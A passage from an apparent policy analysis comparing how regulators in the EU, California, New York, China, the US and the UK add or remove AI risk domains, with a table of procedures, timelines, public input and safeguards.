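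However, an order from senior government officials doesn't always produce a quick change. The White House ordered a revision of NIST's risk management framework in July 2025, and NIST still hasn't published it.

### Speed, openness and safeguards

The times in this table come from past cases where there are any. Those for guidance, high-risk uses and New York's rules are estimates.

| What changes | Who decides | Likely time | Public input | Main safeguard |
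|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code's four risks | AI Office, Commission and AI Board, then each signatory | Up to a year | Extensive in 2024–25, uncertain for updates | Assessment of adequacy |
| The reading of those risks | AI Office | Weeks or months | Optional | Guidance must fit the Act and the Code |
| High-risk uses in the AI Act | Commission | Six months to a year, once the power applies | Consultation of national experts | Legal tests; Parliament or Council can object |
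| Practices banned by the AI Act | Parliament and Council | About a year at best | Public legislative process | Votes in both institutions |
| California's catastrophic risk | Legislature and governor | About a year | Public hearings | Votes and a possible veto |
| Details of New York's definition | Office in the financial regulator | Several months | At least 60 days of comments | Courts can strike down a rule |
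| China's 31 risks | National standards authorities | About 18 months | Normally at least 60 days of comments | Review by a technical committee |
| US and British institutes' mandates | Ministers or the commerce secretary | One day | None required | Questions from legislators afterwards |

The fastest procedures mostly give the public the least say. That may be acceptable when officials add a risk domain in an emergency, because they can drop it if the evidence turns out to be weak, and the main downside is some unnecessary testing. Removing a domain this way is harder to defend, because if nobody tests for the risk, there may be no new results to show that the removal was a mistake.

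Procedures for removing a risk are generally less developed than those for adding one. The clearest exception is the AI Act's high-risk list, from which the Commission can remove a use only by showing that it no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. None of the other lists has a separate test for removal. The Code's chairs took discrimination off the compulsory list with a short explanation, and the UK government used a press release to exclude bias from its institute's work.

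Lawmakers are probably reluctant to remove a risk domain partly because they worry more about missing a danger than about keeping an outdated one. An unnecessary test costs a company money, but people could die if a needed test is missing, and politicians would expect the blame. The public also shows little demand for removals. In the Commission's consultation, most respondents did not call for removing any prohibition or high-risk use.

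Proving that a danger has gone is also difficult. A developer could show that its current model gives poor advice on making a pathogen, but not that its next model will. Tests that show strong safeguards aren't enough to justify removing a risk from the list, since the safeguards may exist only because the risk is listed. Even with a formal procedure for removal, few applications might therefore succeed.

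Companies can often get relief without having a risk domain removed. The Digital Omnibus left Annex III's uses on the high-risk list but postponed the rules for them by 16 months. It also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, when makers of products such as toys and lifts can skip some high-risk requirements because other EU laws provide equal protection, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendments. In California, legislators kept cyberattacks in SB 53 but removed the word "assisting". Changes like these can reduce testing as much as removing a domain would, and they attract less opposition.

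Without a removal procedure, a specified risk could also remain in the Code after the reason for including it is gone. If in five years small, old models can carry out cyberattacks as well as the newest ones, the risk might no longer meet the AI Act's definition, which requires it to be specific to the most advanced models. Signatories would still have to assess it until somebody amended the Code.
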